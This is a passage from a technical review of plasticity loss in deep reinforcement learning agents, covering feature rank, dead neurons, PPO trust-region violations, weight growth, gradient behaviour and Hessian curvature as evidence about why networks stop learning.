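Lyle and colleagues found that rewards strongly affected feature rank in online agents with unlimited access to the game. They trained three agents for 200 million frames with three random seeds each: double DQN, QR-DQN, and a double DQN that also predicted randomly generated signals. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, several agents' features collapsed, most dramatically QR-DQN's. QR-DQN resembles the many-headed model because it has many outputs per action, all trained to predict zero until the agent finds a reward. Predicting the random signals kept the feature rank higher and raised the score.

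Feature rank did not consistently decline in Pong, where rewards are frequent. Yet networks trained on games with frequent rewards got worse at fitting random targets in the probe tasks, so a steady feature rank does not rule out plasticity loss.

The researchers also compared Rainbow's feature rank with its scores in Atari games where it plays worse than people do. The results fell roughly into two groups. Agents with low feature rank scored less than half as much as the average human player, while agents with high feature rank tended to score more. One agent trained on a version of Pong with sparser rewards suffered representation collapse early and solved the game only after its features had recovered.

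Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently high feature rank appears necessary but not sufficient for progress. The Pong run illustrates this because the rank recovered before the score improved, but it is a single run. The correlation across games could also arise because higher scores raise the rank, since an agent that scores well finds more rewards, and more varied rewards train the network to distinguish between states.

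The evidence that high rank is not sufficient is stronger. The researchers attached a second network with random, fixed weights to a Rainbow agent and gave its outputs to the final layer as additional features. This gave the final layer extra directions to use, but the agent did no better than plain Rainbow. Their penalty, which keeps extra outputs close to scaled-up initial values and acts on every layer, did help. The benefit seems to have come from how the earlier layers learned.

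The feature rank declined in most of the 57 Atari games after the first measurement at 10 million frames, even though an improving agent usually sees more varied states, which would tend to raise the rank if the network did not change. But in games with frequent rewards, the rank often rose considerably at the start, as the network learned to separate similar-looking states.

### Learning rate and activation function

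Gulcehre and colleagues found that srank correlates with performance only under restricted conditions. They first trained offline agents on Atari with one algorithm, small minibatches and a narrow range of learning rates. In these runs, agents with higher srank scored higher, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When they added more kinds of network and a much wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features performed as well as the best agents in the narrow comparison, and some with high rank performed badly.

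The researchers trained DQN with 256 combinations of settings on two games, Asterix and Gravitar. The table shows how much higher the average normalized score was for networks with an srank above the median than for the rest. The activation function accounts for part of this difference.

| Game | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| Gravitar | 1.146 | 0.185 |

Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final srank by about 67 on average, more than any other change tested. Comparing ReLU and tanh networks by rank alone would therefore mostly measure the effect of the activation function.

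Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN for 20 million updates at 12 learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. The srank was highest at intermediate rates and low at both ends of the range. The networks had barely begun to learn at the lowest rates, while many of their neurons had died at the highest. A low srank is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has hardly trained or has been damaged by training.

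They explain this with three phases that appear in ReLU networks when training lasts long enough. In the first phase, the srank drops within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviour. In the second, the srank rises and levels off as the agent learns more complex behaviour and its scores improve. In the third, which does not always occur, the srank collapses again, often to 1, and performance often collapses with it. Researchers need to know which phase the network is in to interpret a low srank, and they cannot tell from a single checkpoint.

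The paper's results also suggest that bootstrapping makes collapse more likely but isn't necessary for it. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions, which is supervised learning without bootstrapped targets. The network's srank stayed high with the usual settings but collapsed at large enough learning rates. Bootstrapped training was more vulnerable, producing many dead neurons and severe collapses at lower learning rates.

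In another experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues stopped training an agent after 50 million frames and let it keep playing while a copy learned from the resulting data. The copy's rank stayed level, but its performance fell dramatically. When the copy learned from actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets, its rank rose, but its performance still fell. This is probably not plasticity loss, because the copy could not correct its mistakes by trying its own actions, but it shows that an agent can fail in other ways even when its rank does not fall.

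### PPO and the failure of the trust region

Rank collapse also occurs in PPO, which trains its policy without bootstrapped action values. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo robots, with five runs per setting. They tested both ReLU and tanh networks on the robots. The actor's PCA rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and activation function. The actor's performance collapsed in three games and on three robots.

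More passes over each batch of experience made the rank fall sooner, but the usual number only delayed the collapse. With standard settings, agents playing Phoenix also collapsed when trained for 200 million steps. In that game, the critic's rank was still high when the actor failed.

A collapsed actor gave almost the same probability to every action in every state. Nearly all the neurons in its last hidden layer were dead, so its output depended only on the bias terms of the final layer. The average randomness of its actions was high, which a researcher could easily mistake for healthy exploration.

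PPO limits changes in action probabilities to keep the new policy within a "trust region" around the previous one, which should prevent drastic shifts in the policy. However, limiting the change in an action's probability in one state does not stop updates for other states from changing that probability. These side effects are small when different states have very different features, but when all the features lie along one line, every update affects every state.

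Moalla and colleagues analysed this in a setting with two states and one remaining feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the first action turned out well in both states. With a limit of 10%, PPO should raise that action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.55 in both states. The probability in $y$ reaches 0.55 first because its feature is larger, and PPO then stops updating on $y$. But the updates for $x$ continue and change the same weights, so the probability in $y$ keeps rising. By the time the probability in $x$ reaches 0.55, the one in $y$ is about 0.65, an increase of 29% instead of 10%. If the two features had opposite signs, each state's updates would undo the other's.

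The Atari results fit this account. While the actor's rank was high, it had no clear relation to the size of the trust-region violations, but the violations became extreme as the rank fell to single digits. Around then, the actor also became much worse at fitting random targets and gained less and less from each batch, so it did not recover. Moalla and colleagues suggest that the rank at which this happens may be related to the number of available actions, which was at least eight in these games. That is plausible, since features whose rank is below the number of actions restrict how the policy can vary its action probabilities from state to state.

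Researchers have argued that low rank and trust-region violations make each other worse. To test this, they added a penalty for changing the weighted sums in the hidden layers between one policy and the next. In the Atari games Phoenix and Name This Game, the penalty raised the rank, reduced the violations and prevented the collapse in performance. Controlling the features can therefore help, but the penalty also directly limits how fast the policy can change. It would reduce violations even if rank had no effect, so rank's own role remains uncertain.

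### Damage or useful compression

A lower rank can be a sign of successful learning. A network that plays Pong well should track the ball and paddles and ignore most other differences between screens. Huh and colleagues argued that low-rank features lead to better performance in image classifiers. Gulcehre and colleagues cite that work, and in their own experiments an early drop in srank often came with higher scores. Their DQN agent also outperformed behaviour cloning despite having a much lower rank, and it was more robust to shifted or rescaled screen images. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that robust play does not require high rank.

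Forcing the rank up can make agents perform worse. Gulcehre and colleagues added a second training objective that rewards the network for recognizing altered versions of the same screen. Giving this objective a high weight prevented rank collapse but made the agents play worse, possibly because they could no longer ignore irrelevant details. Moalla and colleagues similarly found that a low rank need not mean failure. In two games with frequent rewards, sharing hidden layers between the actor and critic kept the rank low, but not low enough to be dangerous, and the agents avoided the worst failures. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing led to a complete collapse.

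Representation collapse may harm an agent because its targets change. Lyle and colleagues point out that training gives similar features to inputs with similar targets. This helps a classifier, whose labels stay the same, but an agent may later have to distinguish states to which it has given similar features. In the extreme case, an agent that has found no reward maps every state to features of zero and can hardly learn from the first reward it finds.

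Both views can be right, because one concerns the current targets and the other concerns future ones. Rank is not enough to tell which applies, because it measures how many directions remain, not which ones the network has lost. An agent can lose the direction that encodes the background colour without harm, but it may be unable to win a game if it loses the one that encodes whether the player holds a key. Fitting a new final layer to the values of later policies would show whether the missing directions matter, as the gridworld test did for the optimal values. Without such a test, a moderate fall in rank is weak evidence of plasticity loss, though a fall to one or two directions in a game with many actions is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

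Newer work on image classifiers also leaves unclear how much rank itself matters. Sun and colleagues trained a 12-block vision transformer on 200 tasks in a row. The entropy-based effective rank stayed fairly stable in the early blocks but fell quickly in the deeper ones. Average accuracy was 14.9% below that of a network that started each task with fresh weights. An optimizer that adjusts the size of its steps kept the rank higher and improved accuracy, but it also kept the weights from growing, so the improvement cannot be attributed to rank alone.

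### Whether rank or neuron activity declines first

A dead neuron adds nothing to the features, so their rank cannot exceed the number of active neurons. If 500 of 512 neurons are dead, the rank is at most 12. A low rank does not imply dead neurons, however, because 512 active neurons with identical outputs have a rank of 1. A layer can also lose many neurons without losing rank. If the features of a 512-neuron layer have a rank of 60, more than 400 neurons could die before the rank had to fall.

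Whether neurons die before the rank falls seems to depend on the stage of training. In the offline DQN agents that Gulcehre and colleagues studied, srank first dropped within a few updates, when few neurons were dead, so dead neurons cannot have caused that drop. In the late collapse, many neurons were dead, and their number correlated strongly with the loss of rank. The researchers believe the dead neurons caused both the low rank and the poor performance at that stage.

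A test of ways to choose the best learning rate without playing the game fits this order. Srank was the more useful guide early on, and the number of dead neurons was more useful once most networks had collapsed. After 2 million updates, choosing the network with the highest srank gave an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the one with the fewest dead neurons. After 20 million updates, the figures were 0.40 and 0.25. (The paper defines a regret of 1 as the best possible choice, but its conclusions make sense only if lower is better.)

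In PPO, Moalla and colleagues saw the weighted sums in the actor's last hidden layer grow steadily before the rank fell, and nearly all the neurons were dead by the time performance had collapsed. But dead ReLU neurons cannot fully explain the decline in rank, because it also occurred on three of the four robots when the networks used tanh. Gulcehre and colleagues, however, had found that tanh largely protected their offline agents from late collapse. The two studies used different algorithms, tasks and measures of rank, so tanh may protect only some agents.

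## Weight size, gradients and curvature

A network can learn slowly even if its neurons are active and its features have a high rank. Its progress also depends on how far each update moves the weights and how the loss responds. Researchers therefore track the size of the weights, the gradients and the curvature of the loss.

### How weight size changes the effect of an update

The parameter norm is usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Larger networks have larger norms, so a network's norm is most useful when compared with its value at the start of training.

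Growing weights can make updates too large. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases or normalization, doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs by eight and their sensitivity to a change in any one weight by four. With a squared error, the main part of the loss's curvature scales with the square of that sensitivity, so it grows by a factor of 16. Updates may then overshoot at a learning rate that was safe before. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also links the parameter norm to sharpness and to the sensitivity of the outputs.

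In a network with normalization, growing weights have the opposite effect. Because layer normalization rescales a layer's weighted sums, doubling the weights that produce them changes nothing. As Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, explain, this makes parts of the network scale-invariant. For any $c>0$,

$$f(x;c\theta)=f(x;\theta),\qquad \nabla f(x;c\theta)=\tfrac{1}{c}\nabla f(x;\theta)$$

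where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ are the weights in question. Only the direction of the weights matters, and a change of a given length turns large weights less than small ones.

The table shows what happens when such weights grow to four times their size. The learning rates are set so that both optimizers start with the same step.

| Optimizer | Weight norm | Gradient norm | Length of step | Step relative to weights |
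|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Plain gradient descent | 40 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.06% |
| Adam | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Adam | 40 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25% |

The network computes the same function at both sizes, but each update now has a sixteenth of its former effect under plain gradient descent. Under Adam it has a quarter, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the overall scale of the gradients. Kastner and colleagues define the effective learning rate as $\alpha/\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This formula fits Adam, but under plain gradient descent the step size relative to the weights is proportional to $1/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

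Scale-invariant weights also tend to grow during training. Scaling them does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to them, and a step along it always makes them slightly longer. Steps of length 0.1 would increase the norm from 10 to 20 in 30,000 updates.

Klein and colleagues write that gradients grow with the weights and destabilize training. This is true of networks without normalization, but in scale-invariant networks gradients shrink as the weights grow, so a rising norm is hard to interpret without knowing the architecture. A falling effective learning rate may even be useful, since later work by Lyle and others, cited by Klein and colleagues, suggests that agents may need this built-in slowdown to learn certain behaviours.

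The evidence that growing weights do harm is mixed. According to Klein and colleagues, Juliani and Ash linked greater non-stationarity in PPO to rising parameter norms. However, *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) reports that weights also grew in networks that kept their plasticity, in experiments that trained image classifiers on periodically reshuffled labels.

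### Large value targets

A value-based agent's targets tend to rise as it improves. In the DQN agent's image-labelling tasks from 2023, some versions choose the next image at random. With a reward of 1 for a correct label and a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect agent's correct label has a value of $1+0.99\times100=100$ and an incorrect one has a value of 99. The difference that matters for choosing a label is still 1, but both values now include an offset of 99, which was close to zero at the start of training.

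In 2024, Lyle and colleagues argued that this rising offset, more than changes in the learning problem, had made the agent's network hard to train. They tested this by training a network in two stages, with fixed targets in each. The network first learned random targets, all shifted by the same constant, for images of digits. It then learned new random targets with either the same constant or none. The larger the first constant, the worse the network fitted the new targets in both cases. Layer normalization reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

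Their analysis suggests that the network stores the constant in a single direction of its features, which then becomes much larger than the others. The final layer's bias could hold the constant instead, but gradient descent tends to use the weights. If the final layer receives 512 features that all equal 0.5, one gradient step changes the prediction $512\times0.5^2=128$ times as much through the weights as through the bias.

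Klein and colleagues suggest that large targets also cause large gradients, which enlarge the weights and make the loss sharper. With a squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error, so an error of 50 produces a gradient 50 times as large as an error of 1. Their explanation is plausible, but the damage need not depend on weight growth, because one dominant feature direction slows learning by itself.

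### Gradient norms

The L1 norm of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose 10,000 weights each have a gradient of 0.01. The L1 norm is 100 and the L2 norm is 1. If one gradient then rises to 1 and the rest fall to zero, the L1 norm drops to 1 but the L2 norm doesn't change. According to Klein and colleagues, Abbas and colleagues preferred the L1 norm because a few outliers can dominate the L2 norm.

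A small gradient is a warning only if the loss is high, since a network that already fits its targets also has small gradients. Very large gradients can be worse than small ones. Klein and colleagues report that very large gradients destabilize training on the dog tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent controls 38 action dimensions.

Update size can also be a misleading measure of plasticity. In the reshuffled-label experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues found that updates in leaky ReLU networks grew as the networks lost plasticity, while the gradients at the start of each task shrank.

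### Similarity between gradients

Gradients can also point in unhelpful directions. To check this, in 2023 Lyle and colleagues computed a separate gradient $g_i$ for each training example and compared them in pairs:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

Each entry is a cosine similarity. It is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose three examples have the gradients $(1,0)$, $(-0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$. The matrix is

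$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8&0\\-0.8&1&0.6\\0&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A small step on the first example with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that example's loss by about 0.1, raises the second's by 0.08 and leaves the third's unchanged. The negative entry therefore shows interference between the first two examples. A step on the third can still lower its loss without raising the loss on the other two.

Now suppose the gradients are $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-0.5,0)$:

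$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\\1&1&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All three gradients lie on one line, and the matrix has rank 1. Any step that helps the first two examples hurts the third, so the network cannot adjust them separately. If every entry were 1, a step on one example would help all three. This might be useful generalization, or it might mean that the network can only raise or lower all its predictions together.

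The signs depend on the targets as well as the network. If two states have identical features and both have a predicted value of 5, their loss gradients match when both targets are 10 and are opposite when the targets are 0 and 10. A related matrix, the empirical neural tangent kernel, does not depend on the targets in this way because it compares the gradients of the outputs instead of the loss, and it also keeps the gradients' lengths.

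Lyle and colleagues examined the cosine matrix in double DQN agents on Atari. In several games, the gradients began nearly parallel and later became more independent. Agents whose gradients stayed parallel longer struggled to start learning. In Freeway, the gradients became more independent in every run that made progress and kept their initial pattern in every run that failed. The researchers could not tell whether parallel gradients were a symptom or a cause. New networks also had parallel gradients, so these alone do not show that training has damaged a network.

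### A theory of gradient decline

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* derives a reason for gradients to shrink in agents with a replay buffer. In its simplified model, the agent adds one new sample per round and then fits its value estimates to the whole buffer, starting from the best fit of the round before. The old data exert no pull at that starting point, because the network has already minimized their loss. Unless the targets have moved, only the new sample contributes, and in round $k$ it makes up $1/k$ of the buffer:

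$$\text{initial gradient}=\frac{1}{k}\,(\text{gradient on the new sample})+(\text{effect of changed targets})$$

If the new sample's gradient has a norm of 2, its contribution is 0.02 in round 100 and 0.0002 in round 10,000. The second term is not multiplied by $1/k$. It is zero for the last step of an episode, where there is no later value to bootstrap from, but at other steps it may keep the gradient large. If the buffer discards old samples, the decline also stops once the buffer is full.

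A smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean a weaker ability to learn. Suppose a single weight is fitted to the average of 99 zeros, and then a 10 arrives. The gradient is small because the best value has moved only from 0 to 0.1. The paper responds that an agent's performance depends on its errors along the paths of its current policy and the best policy, and that a buffer full of old data gives those errors little weight. This is a good argument against uniform sampling, but a fresh network trained on the same buffer would have the same objective. Adam would also offset a slow, uniform decline in gradients.

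When an agent in a humanoid running task sampled old data more often, the gradients' L1 norm fell, more neurons were inactive by the gradient measure, and returns dropped. Returns improved when it sampled recent data more often. Both results fit the theory, although recent data may also help because they are more relevant to the current policy.

### Adam after a sudden change

When gradients rise suddenly, Adam can take steps so large that they disable much of a network. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorize the labels of 5,000 digit images, repeatedly reshuffling the labels. With the usual settings, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU neurons stopped responding, although a fresh network could solve the same task perfectly.

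Two changes to the optimizer prevented the failure. The researchers made Adam's running average of squared gradients adapt as fast as its running average of gradients, and they added 0.001 to the average of squared gradients before taking its square root. In the earlier example of a gradient that jumps from 0.001 to 1, these settings reduce the tenth step from about 6.5 times the learning rate to about 0.8 times. An agent that copies its target network at intervals can face similar jumps. DQN implementations often use an unusually large constant in the same formula, which Lyle and colleagues take as a sign that practitioners had found a similar remedy by trial and error.

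Smaller changes in the training targets do less harm. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues replaced between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels at a time, changing smaller fractions more often so that the total was equal. Replacing 1% at a time barely interfered with learning, while larger fractions caused steeper declines.

### The Hessian

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian describes how that slope changes as the weights move. It is the matrix of second derivatives

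$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss $L$ measures the curvature of $L$ in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is the usual measure of sharpness, and the rank of the Hessian is the number of these directions in which the curvature is nonzero.

Sharpness in one direction slows learning in the others because it limits the learning rate. For example, the Hessian of the two-weight loss $L=\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ has eigenvalues 100 and 1. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $a$ by $1-100\alpha$ and $b$ by $1-\alpha$, so $a$ diverges if $\alpha$ is above 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, $a$ reaches zero in one step, but $b$ needs about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. If the larger eigenvalue rises to 1,000, the learning rate has to fall tenfold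 for $a$ to still reach zero in one step, and $b$ then needs about 4,600 steps.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues without computing the whole matrix. The Hessian also depends on the data and targets, so researchers studying plasticity usually measure it on a new task before the network has trained on that task.

### Gradient descent against a random walk

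Training might make a network less plastic just by moving its weights away from their carefully chosen starting values. Lyle and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two copies of a network. One learned action values for images of digits by plain gradient descent. The other's weights moved the same distance at each update, but in a random direction. The team then measured the Hessian of a loss whose targets were each network's current outputs shifted by random amounts.

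Sharpness rose in both copies, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent than in the random walk. The gradients also began to interfere with one another only under gradient descent. The direction of the updates therefore seems to matter as well as their size.

The comparison matches the length of each step but not the total distance from the start. Random steps mostly cancel out, so 10,000 steps of length 0.01 end about 1 unit from the start, while the same number in a consistent direction would end 100 units away. Some of the extra sharpness may come from gradient descent having moved further. In Atari, the researchers saw no obvious correlation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and the agents' scores, but they computed the eigenvalues for only one run per game.

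### Losing directions of curvature

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute plasticity loss to the loss function curving in fewer directions. They measure this by applying the srank formula, with its 99% threshold, to the Hessian at the start of each task, and call the result the Hessian's effective rank. To estimate it with less computation, they use the dot products between the gradients for individual examples, which are the entries of the cosine matrix before division by the gradients' lengths. On a problem small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the estimate was accurate for the first few tasks and somewhat less accurate later.

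The rank fell as plasticity declined in four series of image tasks with rearranged pixels, random labels or new pairs of object types. It stayed relatively constant in networks that kept learning. Feature rank tracked plasticity less consistently, and a penalty that kept it high did not prevent plasticity loss in a network with leaky ReLU.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why missing curvature should slow learning. They study a simplified network whose outputs are a linear function of its trainable weights. With a squared error, the part of the error that lies along eigenvector $q$ shrinks over $K$ updates by the factor

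$$(1-\alpha\lambda_q)^K$$

where $\lambda_q$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 updates, almost nothing remains of an error along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1, but 90% remains if the eigenvalue is 0.01. The network can learn a new task within its budget only if most of the initial error lies in the fast directions.

In their experiments, the Hessian of an ordinary network had many usable eigenvalues early in a series of ImageNet tasks but only a few isolated ones later. Networks with more usable eigenvalues at the start of a task reached higher accuracy. Combining a penalty on large weights with one that raises the rank of the features preserved both curvature and plasticity in three image benchmarks and in the simulated ant with changing friction. The rank penalty alone failed in all four settings.

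Prakash and colleagues call their causal claim empirical, and the combined penalty does not isolate the effect of curvature because it also keeps the weights small. They leave a theory for reinforcement learning to future work. One part of the mechanism may not apply to an agent's critic. A classifier's loss curves less when its predictions are confident. With two classes, the factor that scales this curvature is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.001 at 0.999, so confidence from an old task can flatten the loss on a new one. The squared error that most critics use has no such factor.

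### Too sharp and too flat

One group of studies attributes plasticity loss to too much curvature and the other to too little, but the same network can have both. The table compares three invented Hessians with ten eigenvalues each. The last column shows the number of directions in which 1,000 updates at the given learning rate would remove at least 90% of the error.

| Eigenvalues | Sharpness | Effective rank (99%) | Learning rate | Fast directions |
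|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| One at 1,000, nine at 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Ten at 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the second row, nine of the directions have the same curvature as before. The effective rank falls because one sharp direction now accounts for most of the total curvature. The other nine are flat only relative to it, and learning along them slows because the sharp direction forces a lower learning rate.

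The third row shows a different problem. The loss is flat everywhere, which a much higher learning rate could solve. The flatness shows up in the low sharpness but not in the effective rank, which is the same as in the first row. Reporting several eigenvalues along with the learning rate is therefore more informative than reporting any one of these measures.

### Resets and sharpness-aware optimization

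If sharpness were the main cause of plasticity loss, reducing it should help at least as much as resetting the network. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer designed to reduce sharpness. At each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low under small changes to the weights.

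Klein and colleagues describe a test by Lee and others of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) on 26 Atari games with limited experience. SAM greatly reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of how sharp the loss is. Periodic resets left the loss much sharper than SAM did, but earned higher returns when each method was used alone. Lee and others suggest that a smoother loss makes the network less sensitive to changing inputs but does not help it adapt to changing targets.

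The result is good evidence that sharpness is not the only cause, but weaker evidence about how much sharpness matters, because returns also depend on exploration, and resets change which actions an agent tries.

### Measuring the weights alone

Gradient and curvature measures depend on the data used to compute them. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, use a measure that needs only the weights, called the deviation from isometry (DfI):

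$$\text{DfI}(W)=\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert_F^2$$

$W$ is a layer's weight matrix with one column per neuron, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. It is zero when the columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two neurons that both have weights $(1,0)$ have a DfI of 2. Two neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles, with lengths 2 and 0.5, have a DfI of $(4-1)^2+(0.25-1)^2\approx9.6$.

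Uneven weight matrices can slow learning because gradients pass back through them to earlier layers. If a matrix shrinks a direction by a factor of 1,000, it shrinks the gradient passed back through that direction by the same factor. Kastner and colleagues tested this by initializing networks with weights of the same overall size but different numbers of strong directions. Networks with fewer strong directions needed more updates to memorize a set of digits.

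Han and colleagues prove three theorems that connect a low DfI to other signs of plasticity. In each, $\varepsilon$ is the square root of the DfI.

- **Curvature:** The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian has an upper limit that rises with the DfI of each layer. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a fixed set of active ReLU neurons.
- **Feature rank:** If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the srank of a layer's weighted sums has a lower limit. With 512 independent inputs and neurons, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the limit is about 503.
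- **Dormant neurons:** If $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and the inputs are independent and centred on zero, every dormancy score lies between $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)}$ and its inverse. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, that range is 0.58 to 1.73, so no neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

These guarantees apply when DfI is low, but a high DfI does not imply the opposite. A fresh layer with 512 inputs, 512 neurons and the usual random weights for ReLU has a DfI of about 2,560, far outside the range of the last two theorems, yet it learns well. A layer with 64 inputs and 512 neurons cannot have a DfI below 448, because at most 64 columns can be at right angles to one another. The assumption of centred inputs also fails for most hidden layers, since ReLU outputs are never negative.

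FIRE replaces each weight matrix with approximately the closest one that has a DfI of zero. This left the loss on new data less sharp than a common partial reset did. Another reset method, DASH, reduced sharpness particularly well despite a higher DfI, so DfI does not reliably rank networks by curvature.

Han and colleagues also applied the change once, halfway through training, to DQN agents on three Atari games and SAC agents on three humanoid tasks. The comparison agents continued from the same weights and replay buffers. FIRE improved on training without a reset. It also beat a full reset in Asterix and came close in the other two Atari games. This suggests that an agent can recover much of its ability to learn without losing everything in its weights. But the change also rescales every layer and alters the agent's behaviour, so the lower DfI may not be the only cause of the gains.

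## Whether the internal signs track the ability to learn

A sign such as a high dormant ratio may accompany, predict or cause plasticity loss, and each claim needs different evidence.

To show that a sign accompanies plasticity loss, researchers measure both in the same networks and check that they change together. To show that it predicts the loss, they measure the sign first and learning later. The sign should also predict learning better than the number of updates does, because many quantities in a network drift during training. If plasticity falls steadily while the weights grow steadily, the two will correlate almost perfectly, but plasticity will correlate just as well with the number of updates. To show that the sign causes the loss, researchers have to change only the sign and see whether learning changes. This is hard because resetting a dormant neuron also gives it new weights,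 and a penalty that raises the rank of the features usually changes their scale too.

### The test on 128 agents

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested four proposed causes of plasticity loss on 128 DQN agents. The agents performed the image-labelling tasks described earlier, with either photographs or digits and one of three reward schemes. In the first, the agent earned a reward for naming the correct class. In the second, each image had a random label, so the agent had to memorize the answers. In the third, the classes were numbered from 0 to 9 and only a correct answer on class 9 earned a reward. A correct answer on any other class moved the agent to the next class, and a wrong answer moved it to a random one.

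The agents also differed in their optimizers and random seeds, and the researchers used both fully connected and convolutional networks. During training, they repeatedly gave copies of each network the 2023 probe task and recorded the weight norm, the ranks of the weight matrices and features, and the number of inactive neurons. The main text gives the interval between target network updates as 1,000 steps, but the appendix gives it as 10,000. The discrepancy matters because these updates were the main source of non-stationarity under two of the reward schemes.

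Each of the four measures correlated positively with plasticity in some settings and negatively in others. With photographs, agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity, but with digits they tended to lose slightly less. The sign of the correlation also depended on the images for weight rank, and on the reward scheme for feature rank and inactive neurons. Even where the correlations had the expected sign they were weak, and in many settings there was no correlation.

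Lyle and colleagues concluded that none of the four measures explains plasticity loss. They reasoned that a quantity cannot be a cause if its correlation with plasticity loss changes sign between experiments.

### Whether a cause must correlate consistently

A harmful quantity can correlate with high plasticity if something helpful grows alongside it. Suppose each unit of weight growth lowers a plasticity score by 1, and each unit of improvement in the features raises it by 2. If the two are unrelated, runs with larger weights score lower on average. If they grow at the same rate, each unit of weight growth comes with a net gain of 1, so runs with larger weights score higher even though weight growth is as harmful as before.

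A cause may also operate in only some settings. Dead neurons can't explain the differences between runs in which hardly any neurons die, so in those runs their correlation with plasticity will be near zero and its sign will depend on chance. The same 2023 paper describes two ways a network can lose plasticity. Adam's oversized steps can disable most of its neurons, or gradual changes in curvature can slow learning while the neurons still work. If there are several causes, no single one will correlate strongly with plasticity in every setting. Some causes may also matter only past a threshold. For example, a fall in feature rank from 10 to 1 might ruin an agent even if a fall from 400 to 300 had no effect.

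Weak correlations also change sign easily by chance. If 64 agents saw photographs and 64 saw digits, a true correlation of 0.1 would come out negative in about 22% of samples of 64. Researchers are more likely to find such a reversal when they compare more settings.

Any of the four signs may therefore still contribute to plasticity loss. The test is much stronger evidence against using any one of them as a general measure of it. A researcher who finds a large weight norm in an unfamiliar agent cannot tell from that alone whether the agent has lost plasticity. The result is also evidence against any one of the four being the sole cause.

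Lyle and colleagues prefer curvature as the explanation, but it was not among the four measures. They support it with the shape of the learning curves on the probe tasks and the effects of several remedies. Layer normalization, which tends to smooth the loss, preserved plasticity in the image-labelling tasks, as did periodically resetting the last layer and using a "two-hot" output, which predicts a probability for each of a set of values instead of a single number. Neither weight decay, which penalizes large weights, nor shrinking the weights and mixing in random ones helped.

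Those remedies are closer to a causal test than the correlations are. If large weights had been the main problem, shrinking them should have helped, but the weight-decay coefficient was only 0.00001, which may have been too small to matter. Layer normalization also changes much more than curvature. It improved double DQN's scores across the 57 Atari games, but Lyle and colleagues say they cannot definitively attribute this to better plasticity.

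### Changing the weights but not the predictions

ReLU networks allow a cleaner intervention. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\gamma$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\gamma$, changes the gradients but not the network's predictions. With $\gamma = 1/8$, the gradient for the incoming weights becomes eight times as large, and the gradient for the outgoing weights becomes one eighth as large. Because the incoming weights are also one eighth of their original size, a step of plain gradient descent makes a relative change to them 64 times as large as before.

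In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) used this to check a short probe on small supervised networks. They rescaled a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer and trained copies on new tasks. With $\gamma$ at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the response to training changed by a median of 0.21, 0.68 and 1.45 standard deviations, respectively, beyond the noise between repeated measurements. At 1/8, the strongest setting, the effect was positive in 11 of 12 networks.

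This is good evidence that the weights affect later learning in ways that current predictions do not reveal. It does not isolate one sign, because rescaling changes the weight norm, the gradients and the curvature together. The reported figures give the size of the change in learning but not its direction.

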